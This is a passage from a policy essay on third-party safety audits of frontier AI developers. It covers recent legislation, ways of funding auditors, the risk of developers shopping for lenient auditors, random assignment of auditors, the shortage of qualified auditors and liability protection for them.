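- Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, as Fox-Sowell also reported. Developers there can't avoid a bad audit by declining to have one.
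- Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April, after votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* set a deadline of November 1 for the report and asked for advice on licensing if the study favoured a framework.
- Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom.
- In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Fathom (2026). It would license competing verifiers and hold them and the developers to a single standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

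In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but thought it lacked truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, an auditor who arrives a year later can't easily tell whether a company set a safety threshold before or after seeing the result.

### Five ways to pay

Money can reach an auditor in several ways, and each gives someone influence.

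| Source of money | Who gains influence | Where the pressure may lead | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fee from the developer | The developer | Favourable verdicts | Someone else assigns the auditor and fixes the fee |
| A levy on all developers | Whoever runs the fund | Tests that suit the largest companies, if the industry runs it | A rate set by law and an independent board |
| An insurer | The insurer | Close attention to insured losses and little to other harms | Separate funding for tests of uninsured dangers |
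| A public budget | Politicians and officials | Whatever the government of the day prefers | Funding for several years and a duty to publish |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Depends on donors' beliefs and investments | Several donors, who disclose their shares in AI companies |

Developers and charities pay for most assessments today, and developers also provide free computing. OpenAI covered about $400,000 worth of AI processing for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Stan. An auditor that refused fees but relied on free computing could still be unable to finish its work if the developer withdrew it, so an independent fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries.

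A levy could raise enough money at a very low rate. If leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $100 million, enough for 100 audits at the second level's minimum estimated cost. Because the levy would be based on revenue, a developer could not save money by agreeing to a narrower audit.

Brundage and colleagues see insurers as promising, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This incentive works best for ordinary harms such as faulty software. An insurer that limits its cover to $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for research on the larger disaster.

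Business customers could also pay, since they want to know whether a product is safe. But once one customer has paid for an audit and the results are public, the others can read them for free. Rating agencies had the same problem with investors.

Brundage and colleagues found little evidence comparing these schemes and did not recommend one. A levy seems best for audits that cover catastrophic risks, because the developers that create the risk would pay without becoming an auditor's clients. It would do much less good if developers could still choose their auditors, since lenient auditors would attract more work and collect more from the fund. Direct payment by developers would do less harm if a regulator set the fee and assigned the auditor.

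### The race to the lenient auditor

Licensing can help prevent this race by excluding bad auditors, but only if the licensing body regularly finds out who is doing poor work. Gujarat's auditors reported dirty plants as clean even though they were certified and could lose their certificates for cheating.

Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. That could work for common harms, such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal which auditors are careless. Suppose a careful auditor's clients have a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and a careless auditor's clients have a 3 percent chance. Over ten years, the careful auditor has a 90 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 74 percent chance. A regulator that waited for disasters would usually see no difference between them.

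Repeating a sample of each auditor's work would reveal much more. The regulator could also assign auditors randomly from those qualified for the job, so that being lenient would not bring in more clients. Auditors could still compete if the regulator gave more work to those whose findings were confirmed by the repeated work, which would reward accuracy, as the bonus did in Gujarat.

Assigning auditors has drawbacks. A new auditor might need months to understand a leading developer's systems, and frequent changes would expose the company's secrets to more people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated settings. A three-year assignment would give an auditor time to learn, and the developer could not end it early over a bad report. Developers should be able to object to an auditor with a real security problem or ties to a rival, but they should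 have to give the regulator their reasons. Otherwise a company could keep objecting until it got the auditor it wanted.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of leading AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Requiring every developer to have a thorough audit could therefore lead to many rushed audits, and inexperienced firms might meet the demand by filling in checklists.

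The shortage of auditors is more serious at higher levels of assurance. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for six months a year, the work would take the equivalent of 40 full-time people. If each needed a permanent team of 30, it would take 300 people, which could be nearly everyone in the field. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could cover the lower levels fairly soon but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest.

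One proposal is to train academics as auditors, since many already have the technical skills, and to let specialist groups work under a lead auditor. Someone who recently left a developer could answer a narrow technical question without leading the audit. A large accounting firm could manage the interviews and records while a biosecurity group tested the model, though the lead auditor should remain responsible for the whole report.

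Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. In other industries, it is a common warning sign when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor with no other income would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15 percent, and there are not many more than seven leading developers. A levy would ease this problem because the auditor's income would come from the fund, whichever developers it examined.

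Auditors might also avoid the riskiest companies for fear of lawsuits. A group that earns $1 million from an audit could not afford a long court case against a developer whose shares had fallen after the audit report. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted methods, but not a general immunity that would leave nobody responsible for a bad audit.

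Regulators could begin with yearly second-level audits of the few most advanced developers and extend them as more auditors qualify. They could assign auditors from the start, even if only four or five groups are qualified. Waiting for the profession to grow would give developers years to build relationships with auditors they chose themselves, and both would then have a reason to oppose a switch to assigned auditors.
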